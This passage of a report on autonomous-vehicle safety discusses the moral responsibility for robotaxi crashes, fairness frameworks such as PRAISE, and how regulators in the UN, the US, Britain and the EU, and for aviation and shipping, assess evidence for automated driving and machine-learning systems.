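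Porter and colleagues suggest that a robotaxi stop safely before it hands control to its passengers or a remote operator, so that they do not become "moral crumple zones", people blamed for crashes they had little power to prevent. A company that relies on an operator to prevent crashes should also have to show that an attentive person would have enough time and information to do so.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

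In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a military conflict. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees to answer for what the robots do.

A driverless taxi company could adapt this by having its chief executive sign for each major release. Victims would know who had to answer to them, and the executive would have a strong reason to demand good evidence before signing. But signing wouldn't give the executive control over the network. An executive who took every reasonable precaution would still be punished for bad luck, though having consented makes this less unfair.

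The promise would also mean little unless failure had definite consequences, such as having to explain it in public, give up a bonus or withdraw the fleet. The proposal therefore works better for assigning duties after a crash than for establishing guilt.

### Whether there is a gap at all

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects Sparrow's argument and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. One argument against the responsibility gap is that a machine can bear blame if it makes choices in the moral sense, and if it doesn't, its behaviour results from choices people made. Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to argue that there are cases in between. Some future machine may be such a case, but this doesn't describe a pedestrian detector well, because people chose its training data, its tests and its release date.

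They can also foresee harm in general without foreseeing each crash. Waymo's managers, for example, can expect about three injury crashes in a typical week, many of them caused by other drivers. A company that releases a fleet knowing roughly how many people will be hurt is responsible for the decision to impose that risk, although Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it doesn't rule out any particular error.

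In a few remaining cases, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Careful developers could meet every reasonable standard and their car could still hit someone in a costume that nobody had thought to test, just as a well-tested drug can have a rare side effect that may be nobody's fault. The car company can still owe the victim an explanation, a repair to the software and compensation, which the law can require without proof of moral guilt.

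Proving carelessness may be a bigger problem in practice, because investigators often can't tell why a network made a mistake, and different teams may have handled its data, labels and training. The log of decisions that AMLAS requires would at least show who chose the data and why.

### Slightly safer or much safer than people

A company responsible for the risk it imposes needs to know how much risk is acceptable. The simplest argument for early release is that even a car slightly safer than a human driver prevents injuries. In a city with 1,000 serious traffic injuries a year, driverless cars that took over a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer than people would prevent 10 injuries a year, or 50 over five years. Those 50 injuries would happen if the company waited five years to release a car that was 80% safer.

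This assumes that early release doesn't change when the better car arrives. The better car would prevent 80 injuries a year. If early crashes led to a ban that delayed it by a year, the delay would lead to more injuries than early release had prevented. If experience on the road brought the better car forward by a year, the case for early release would be much stronger. The disagreement is therefore partly about politics and engineering as well as ethics.

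A small improvement is also very hard to demonstrate. If a car is 10% safer than human drivers, a company must drive it the distance over which human drivers would have about 600 crashes to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is safer. If the car is 80% safer, the company only needs the distance over which human drivers would have about 6 crashes. A regulator who accepts cars that are only slightly safer will therefore often have to approve them without proof that they are safer at all.

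For passengers who would otherwise drive sober and attentively, the right comparison is with drivers like themselves, not the average driver. Suppose such drivers crash half as often as average. A car that crashes 20% less often than average would still crash 60% more often than they do, so they would have good reason to wait for one that crashes no more than half as often as the average driver. The same car would make the streets safer if it mainly replaced drunk drivers. Pedestrians bear the risk whether or not they chose to use the service.

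Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is a more than fivefold improvement, which meets most of these objections for injuries on the streets where it operates. It falls short of the tenfold improvement that Gottschalk and colleagues guessed the public would expect. Even an accurate measure of public opinion wouldn't settle what is fair to a minority who face more risk than everyone else.

*Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) includes among the ethical issues the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a developer must keep reducing risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, even if its cars are already safer than human drivers. Suppose an extra sensor costs $1,000 for each of 3,000 cars and would prevent three serious injuries over the cars' lifetime. That is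 $1 million per injury prevented, and someone has to judge whether it is too much.

### When total injuries fall and one group's rise

Average safety can improve while some people become less safe. In the invented example below, a city replaces all its human drivers with driverless cars that have trouble recognising wheelchair users.

| People injured each year | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
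|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 800 | 350 |
| Cyclists | 90 | 60 |
| Pedestrians on foot | 100 | 70 |
| Wheelchair users in the street | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

Total injuries halve, but if the city has 5,000 wheelchair users, each one's annual risk rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250.

A strict rule that no group may become less safe would delay the cars' release until engineers had fixed the problem. If that took three months, the city would have about 125 more injuries than with immediate release, while wheelchair users would have two or three fewer. Those numbers make the rule hard to defend. However, wheelchair users could reasonably object to bearing more risk so that others can be safer, especially if the cars have no room for a wheelchair.

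The company usually has other options. It could make the cars slow down near anyone the network can't classify confidently, or keep them away from a rehabilitation hospital until the repair is ready. If such measures would protect wheelchair users with little burden on everyone else, wheelchair users have a strong objection to immediate, unrestricted release, even though it reduces total harm.

### How PRAISE puts fairness into a safety case

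Porter and colleagues call their argument pattern PRAISE, for principles-based ethics assurance. Its main claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. They define a use as acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system, so an objection counts against deployment only if there is good reason for it.

The pattern has four main principles, borrowed from medical ethics. The system should benefit people, avoid unjustified harm, respect human autonomy, and distribute benefits and risks fairly. Transparency supports all four. Developers list the benefits, remaining risks and constraints on autonomy for each affected group, and use these lists to argue that the distribution is fair.

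This last argument requires that no group bear only risk, and that people who bear risk for very little benefit receive compensation. Porter and colleagues hold that developers who can't meet these conditions shouldn't deploy the system. The system also mustn't entrench existing inequalities. The affected groups or their representatives work towards an agreement through reflective equilibrium, with an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop the most powerful from dominating.

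Porter and colleagues apply the pattern to an imaginary robotaxi service from a city's main railway station. Passengers gain convenience, while taxi drivers may lose their jobs and low-income residents may have to go further for affordable transport. An agreement might require retraining for the drivers, published air-quality measurements, and changes to the streets for vulnerable pedestrians.

In the wheelchair example, PRAISE would rule out a service that increased wheelchair users' risk without benefiting them. It is less clear whether PRAISE would allow the service if the company made its cars accessible or paid compensation. A more convenient journey might compensate for a longer wait, but perhaps not for twice the chance of injury. PRAISE leaves that judgement to the people discussing it, who may disagree.

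Such claims need evidence as much as claims about braking do:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users face no extra risk | Detection rates by group, track tests, later injury records | Staged encounters may differ from real ones |
| They benefit from the service | Completed trips and waiting times for accessible cars | City averages may hide badly served areas |
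| Taxi drivers receive meaningful compensation | A funded retraining scheme and the drivers' later earnings | Training may not lead to jobs |
| Affected groups accept the terms | Records of who took part, their objections and the resulting changes | Representatives may not speak for everyone |

Testing whether a detector misses some groups of people more often than others takes a lot of data. If it misses 1% of pedestrians on foot and 2% of wheelchair users, testers need about 2,300 independent encounters with each group for an 80% chance of finding the difference. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a random sample would need about 230,000 pedestrians to include 2,300 wheelchair users. Testers therefore need to seek out wheelchair users instead of relying on ordinary driving data.

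PRAISE is a template with a hypothetical example, so it offers no evidence that using it makes decisions fairer. It also leaves out responsibility, which Porter and colleagues expect a separate argument to cover.

### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects PRAISE to the engineering evidence. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument combines PRAISE for ethics, SACE for the whole system, and AMLAS for a model trained for one purpose. A fourth part covers general-purpose models, such as large language models, that developers build into a product.

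The connections between the ethics, system and model arguments matter more than the list of arguments. Suppose the ethics argument includes a claim that wheelchair users face no extra risk. The system argument could then include a requirement for the car to leave them enough room and to slow down when it is uncertain. The model argument would include a minimum detection rate for wheelchair users and a requirement for enough examples of them in the training and test data. If the detector fell below the minimum rate, a reviewer could trace the failure back to the fairness claim. If that claim were in a separate ethics document, it would appear unaffected.

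Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' point that there is little robust evidence for regulating through safety cases, and say that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible. Adding ethical claims doesn't remove that weakness and may make a safety case harder to review, because an engineer who can check a braking distance may have no training in judging whether compensation is fair. Participants at a York symposium expected trade-offs between safety and ethics to affect system design, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *From Innovation to Assurance* (2025).

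### What aviation professionals told EASA

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) surveyed people who work in aviation about eight hypothetical uses of AI. The survey ran for three weeks, closed in January 2024 and received 231 valid responses, according to *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025). Ratings for comfort, trust and acceptance averaged 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, with trust lowest at 4.3. Respondents were least favourable to a system that would take over air traffic controllers' work and erode their skills, and most favourable to one that assigned airlines to airport terminals.

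One case concerned a digital air traffic controller working alongside a human. It fails, and two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, though nobody is hurt. Respondents chose who should be responsible and who should be accountable:

| Who should answer for the failure | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic service provider | 34% | 39% |
| Designer of the digital controller | 23% | 13% |
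| Approval or oversight authority | 16% | 27% |
| Manufacturer | 15% | 15% |
| Human controller | 13% | 6% |

Few respondents wanted the nearest human to take the blame, although one feared that "any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine". The answers don't show whether respondents believe in a responsibility gap, because "nobody" wasn't one of the five choices.

The sample also limits what the survey can show. EASA recruited respondents through its AI community and digital channels, so they were self-selected. About 81% were men, 78% were senior professionals, and 76% worked directly with AI. Their views may differ from those of other aviation staff, and the survey didn't cover passengers.

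Some of the published interpretation is also too favourable or too vague. Berlenga treats 3.5 as the middle of the 1 to 7 scale, but the middle is 4, so the average of 4.4 is only just positive and the trust score of 3.9 for monitoring pilots' bodies is slightly negative. The summary says that two thirds of respondents rejected at least one case, but the count was 171 of 231, or 74%. Even that figure makes respondents seem more hostile than they were, because someone with a 16% chance of rejecting each of the eight cases independently would have a 75% chance of rejecting at least one.

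Respondents agreed much more strongly about regulation. All but 4 of the 231 wanted rules on accountability for highly automated and AI-based systems.

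## What laws and regulators accept as evidence

Governments are writing rules for autonomous systems, but they disagree about what a company should have to prove, who should judge the proof, and whether this should happen before a system goes into use or only after something goes wrong.

### The two UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two regulations on automated driving systems. The two have similar requirements but belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement and suits countries where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Countries that apply the regulation accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the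 United States and China, and each member decides how much of the regulation to put into national law.

Regulation 185 will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July and gave them six months to do so. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this regulation. The other regulation doesn't change American law automatically, and the law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it into its own rules. China told a UN meeting in January that its national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

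Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, which is based on the draft, describes four main kinds of evidence that a company must provide to get approval for a driverless taxi. One is a safety management system, the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks from development to the end of the car's service. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically. An auditor might ask how the company decides that a retrained network is ready for the road, then check the records of one recent release to see whether staff followed the procedure.

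The company also needs a safety case, built much like those described earlier, to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. It must state the system's operational design domain. The authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or extra tests if it finds the argument unconvincing.

To support the safety case with credible tests, manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and real driving, and show how far the simulator's results can be trusted. An authority also needs to check how many track failures the simulator missed, because overall agreement with track tests can look reassuring even when the simulator misses failures.

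After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. The cars must also record safety data in a standard format, and investigators must be able to retrieve that data.

UN News reports that the draft requires the system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, but it is harder to measure without separate mileage figures for competent drivers. The draft's other driving requirements are equally general, such as the requirement that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance thresholds.

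### Why most pass/fail tests went

An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157, shows what a numerical requirement looks like. It covers automated lane keeping, mainly on motorways. If another vehicle cuts in ahead, the car must avoid a collision when, among other conditions, the time to collision at that moment is greater than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. For a car closing at 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. A tester can stage the manoeuvre on a track, measure the time and give a clear verdict.

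This works for one manoeuvre on a road without pedestrians. On a city street, the regulator would need a rule for every combination of cyclist, van, junction and weather, and the semantic gap would make many of those rules impossible to write. Even defining a road user was difficult. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* records that the experts agreed to discuss the proposal further.

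Passing a short list of tests is also weak evidence. If a car hits one pedestrian in every 100 who step out in front of it, it will still pass 50 such tests in a row about 60% of the time. If its developers know the 50 tests in advance, they can train the network on them and make a pass almost certain.

Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts therefore rely more on management systems, safety cases and reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles had already moved partly in this direction. They keep performance requirements and tests, but add documentation from the manufacturer because the systems are so complex. The EU at first allowed approval only for small series of vehicles, and a 2026 amendment lifts that limit for cars that park themselves without a driver.

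### What the UN rules still leave open

Governments adopted the rules before working out how to apply them all. In September 2026 British officials listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A manufacturer could therefore face a requirement without knowing what evidence the authority will accept. A separate guidance document, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), is meant to make authorities more consistent.

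In October, Japan proposed that the UN group consider special requirements for end-to-end systems. It was concerned that their decisions are hard to interpret or reproduce, and hard to trace after an accident. The regulations don't prescribe any technology, so they cover both Waymo's design and Tesla's, but they also let a company choose a design that gives assessors less to inspect. Requiring a readable planned path or object list would give assessors more to inspect.

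Retraining is also a problem because it changes a system after an authority has approved it. The Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that would cover data, training, testing and changes, so that authorities would not have to approve each model update. A fleet that updates its software every few weeks could hardly operate if each version needed a long official review. But a sound process can still release a bad version, as when a change to Waymo's prediction software led its cars to drive past school buses. The proposal would be safer if updates above some level of risk still needed the authority's approval before release.

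The European Commission has been testing metrics that could warn of danger before people get hurt. It used American data on human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When one crash and one stretch of normal driving were compared at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly ranked the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This metric is useful for rear-end collisions, but it would give little warning of a network that fails to detect a pedestrian, because the distance to the vehicle ahead may be normal until the impact.

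### American self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before sale, but checks compliance afterwards. Federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective. They cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, but no federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives.

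Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, is a test of this arrangement. Tesla began commercial service with a few Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026, after certifying that they met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the inquiry's purpose is to examine the process and data behind the certification, including the extent to which Tesla decided that some standards don't apply to the car.

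A week later NHTSA issued a Special Order, a legal demand for answers under oath, with 21 requests and penalties of up to $139 million. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers were never meant for a car without one. One difficulty for Tesla is that the braking standard requires a "foot control" to activate the brakes. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October but marked its whole response confidential. Outsiders therefore can't judge its argument.

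Tesla reasonably argues that mirrors are of no use in a car without a human driver, and NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, has made the same point. The agency has begun eight rulemakings to update old standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, but Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the existing standards stay in force until the rulemakings are finished. The legal dispute is largely about whether a manufacturer can decide on its own that a standard doesn't apply.

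None of this shows whether the Cybercab drives safely. Adding an unused brake pedal would remove one of Tesla's legal problems without making the car better at detecting people. Waymo's taxis have steering wheels and pedals, so Waymo can certify them without an exemption, and no federal official has to judge the driving software before release. States can demand more. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars, and it suspended Cruise's after the 2023 collision. Federal oversight otherwise depends mainly on crash reports, which have the gaps described earlier, and on investigations and recalls.

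### Zoox's exemption

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also has a car without manual controls but asked for permission to use it. NHTSA had let Zoox demonstrate the car on public roads in 2025. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) published Zoox's application for commercial use and invited comments until 10 April. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026), the agency exempted the car from parts of eight standards in late July, the first US approval for paid rides in a car without human controls. The exemption lasts until 31 July 2028.

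*NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, by Baker Donelson, another American law firm, explains that the decision rested on a finding that the car is as safe overall as a vehicle that meets the standards. Such a finding takes more judgement than checking whether a car has a pedal. If a car has no mirrors, for example, officials have to consider what its sensors and software do instead. The United States therefore already accepts something like a safety argument, but only when a car lacks equipment that the standards require.

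The exemption process also produced better public evidence than self-certification. NHTSA's published decision on Zoox is 14 pages long, while the public version of Tesla's answer is one sentence. But exemptions are temporary and, by law, cover no more than 2,500 vehicles a year, so they can't support a national fleet for long. NHTSA has changed its rules to let exemptions cover vehicles a company has already built, which could help Tesla if it applied.

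### Planned American driving tests

Morrison wants federal rules on how automated cars behave. NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies", or driving skills, and create tests for them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". The agency aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

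NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and is taking comments until at least 31 July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and work zones. The United States may therefore require fixed driving tests by law but cover safety cases only in voluntary guidance. The SELF DRIVE Act, proposed in Congress, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

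US law requires federal safety standards to be objective, which explains much of the difference from the UN approach. Whether a car is "free from unreasonable risk" is largely a matter of judgement, so NHTSA would have trouble fitting a rule requiring this into the existing form of a federal safety standard. Unless Congress changes the law, the agency has good reason to prefer tests, even where they cover only part of the problem.

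### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The government judges whether a car meets this test before authorising it, using a statement of safety principles that ministers must write. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads in Britain overall.

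A car could meet one of these aims but not the other. A car that drives as well as a careful person could still make the roads more dangerous if it were so cheap that people travelled much further. The Act requires ministers to pursue both aims but leaves them to decide what evidence is enough.

Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. If the car can hand control back to a person on board, that person is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences while the system is driving. If nobody on board has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act assigns legal responsibility in advance, much as Champagne and Tonkens proposed for military robots, but to a company instead of one senior person.

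Once a vehicle is authorised, officials can demand information, suspend the authorisation and appoint inspectors to investigate incidents. The responsible company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information that matters to safety. A company that left out a fact as important as the dragging in Cruise's San Francisco collision would risk prosecution.

Most of this depends on detailed regulations. The government began collecting evidence for the safety principles in June 2025 and consulted on the wider framework from December 2025. It aimed to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services to spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. A taxi-like service needs consent from the local licensing authority as well as a national permit.

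### EASA's proposal for aviation

European aviation regulators already require approval before use, and they want to know in detail how engineers developed the software. EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, adapts this approach to machine learning. EASA published it in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026.

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. A Level 1 system assists people, for example by highlighting a runway on a pilot's display. A Level 2 system works with a person as a team and may carry out decisions under that person's supervision. A Level 3 system works with much less human involvement, or none. The proposal covers only the first two levels, so it excludes a drone that chooses its own route without supervision.

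Within those levels, EASA proposes learning assurance, a set of checks on a component's development from specification to installation, much like the AMLAS stages. Developers must also address ethical questions and consider whether the human can understand the system's output well enough to use it properly. These requirements are meant to replace some of the traceability that DO-178C gets from linking code to requirements, though developers can still trace requirements only as far as the data.

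The proposal covers supervised learning, which uses labeled examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled ones. It excludes reinforcement learning and systems that keep learning while in use, and leaves generative AI to later work. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train a machine to choose actions, so EASA's first rules are strongest for perception and weakest for autonomous decisions.

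That caution is defensible because reinforcement learning is harder to assess than supervised learning. An assessor of a supervised system can check whether the labelled images cover the runways where the aircraft will land. In reinforcement learning, the system's own actions determine which situations it meets during training, so the assessor also has to judge the simulator and the rewards. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. Until EASA completes those rules, a company with a learned component has to agree with the agency on much of the evidence case by case.

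### How the EU AI Act treats vehicles and aircraft

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI include risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight and accuracy. Most of them don't apply directly to cars, aircraft or trains, because the EU already has separate safety laws for those. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws, and EASA's proposal is an early result.

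This spares carmakers from proving the same thing to two authorities. It also means the Act's dates are a poor guide to when vehicles will face AI requirements. The Act originally applied its rules for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Neither date is a deadline for the Commission to finish new rules for learned components in cars.

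Mobile robots in factories and warehouses come under different rules. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires an outside body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The warehouse robot described earlier could avoid this assessment if a simple laser scanner stopped its motors, even if a neural network chose its route. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the safety function simple.

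### Product liability after a crash

Courts judge evidence too, but only after someone has been harmed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to bring it into national law. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

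An injured pedestrian could find it almost impossible to prove a defect in a neural network. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

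Suppose a carmaker sends out an update after which its cars sometimes fail to detect people pushing bicycles. Under the directive, the company can't escape liability just because the car was safe when it left the factory, since the company still controlled the software. It may also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Good records of its data, tests and release decisions would help the company defend itself, but they could also show that it knew about the fault.

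Companies may have an important defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Its effect on machine learning is uncertain because courts could ask either what engineers could have predicted or what testing could have revealed. For example, a company couldn't have predicted from a network's weights that it would respond wrongly to a bicycle, but an afternoon of testing with a bicycle might have revealed the mistake. The defence will help in far fewer cases if courts ask what testing could have revealed. Member states can restrict this defence.

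Liability gives companies a reason to make their systems safe even where regulators have set no standard. This incentive is weaker when many people are each harmed a little, when victims never learn that software played a part, or when a start-up would go bankrupt before paying. Road victims in Europe usually claim from the vehicle's insurer first, so most demands for technical evidence may come from insurers.

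### Ships and military systems

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026 and, after several years of experience with it, a mandatory version that would take effect in January 2032. The code sets goals instead of prescribing equipment. An owner has to describe how the ship will operate, define the conditions it can handle, assess the risks and plan a safe fallback if it leaves those conditions. The country where the ship is registered judges the evidence. A human master must be responsible for the ship but doesn't have to be on board. There are far fewer ships than road vehicles to collect crash statistics from, so the case for learning slowly under a voluntary code is stronger for shipping, but a serious collision could happen before the mandatory rules take effect.

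Military systems mostly fall outside civilian rules, and the EU AI Act excludes them. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including against adversaries who adapt. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before formal development and again before use, and changes to a system require further testing. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate. The armed forces both buy these systems and judge whether they are safe, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence because it is secret. The Nimrod's failed safety case is therefore a relevant warning.

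### The regimes compared

| Regime | Main evidence | Who judges it | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Audited management system, safety case, credible tests, reports from service | National approval authority | Before sale and during use | Due around the end of January 2027 unless blocked |
| US self-certification | Compliance with equipment standards | Manufacturer, with later checks by NHTSA | Before sale, then if NHTSA investigates | In force, with driving tests planned |
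| US exemption | Overall safety equal to that of a compliant vehicle | NHTSA, after public comment | Before commercial use | Zoox's runs until July 2028 |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Ability to drive safely and legally | Government | Before use and during use | Target of late 2027 for the full Act |
| EASA's proposal | Learning assurance, human factors, ethics | Aviation authority | Before use, with later oversight | Proposed, for Levels 1 and 2 |
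| EU product liability | Defect, damage and their connection | Court | After harm | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| IMO code | Risk assessment against stated goals | Country of registration | Before and during operation | Mandatory version planned for 2032 |
| US military directive | Realistic tests and senior review | Department of Defense | Before development and before use | 2023 revision |

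### Flexible safety cases or fixed tests

Supporters of safety cases point out that nobody can write a complete specification for driving in a city. A safety case can cover the hazards of a particular design, including ones the regulator has never thought of. A company that uses only cameras can explain how its system handles low sun, while one that uses lidar can explain what happens when the lidar gets dirty. A fixed list of tests would either miss such differences or grow too long to use.

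But the regulator needs staff who can tell a good argument from a bad one. They may have to judge training data, simulators and crash statistics using information that the applicant chose and understands better than they do. A short-staffed authority could fail in the same way as the Nimrod's independent adviser. Even supporters such as Habli and colleagues concede that the evidence for regulating through safety cases is thin.

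Under the UN system, one country's approval counts in others. Switzerland asked in January whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that accept a foreign approval. Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. Accepting foreign approvals spares countries from repeating the work, but a manufacturer could take a weak safety case to the authority least likely to notice its faults. Shared guidance would help prevent this, as would letting the accepting countries see the evidence.

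Fixed tests need less expertise than safety cases and are easier to enforce. For example, a court can settle whether a car has a foot control for its brakes. With a safety case, a company can't be sure beforehand what will satisfy an authority, and the authority may struggle to prove later that a reasonable-looking argument was inadequate. Morrison wants certainty partly to avoid these disputes.

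Fixed tests are also good at excluding systems that are plainly not ready. Nobody would need a long safety case to reject the Autoware system described earlier, which lacked most of the driving skills assessed. But passing a fixed test doesn't show that a system is safe enough. The Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on would have passed a test that ended once the car had stopped. Testers can improve tests by lengthening them, varying them and keeping the details secret, but these changes give companies less of the certainty that was the main attraction of tests.

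Regulators could combine methods, requiring every car to pass a set of driving tests and using the safety case for everything the tests leave out. The UN rules already allow authorities to order tests, and NHTSA's possible guidance includes safety cases. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the UN rules but treats them as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

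A regulator could also make a flexible safety case more definite by holding the company to its own predictions. Suppose a company states that its fleet will have no more than one serious injury crash per 5 million miles, which means at most two on average over 10 million miles. A system that met this prediction would have about a 2% chance of six or more such crashes over that distance. If the fleet had that many, the regulator could restrict the service without finding the fault in the network. The company would know the limit in advance because it had set the figure itself. The regulator would still have to decide whether one crash per 5 million miles was acceptable, and the public would bear the risk while the miles accumulated.
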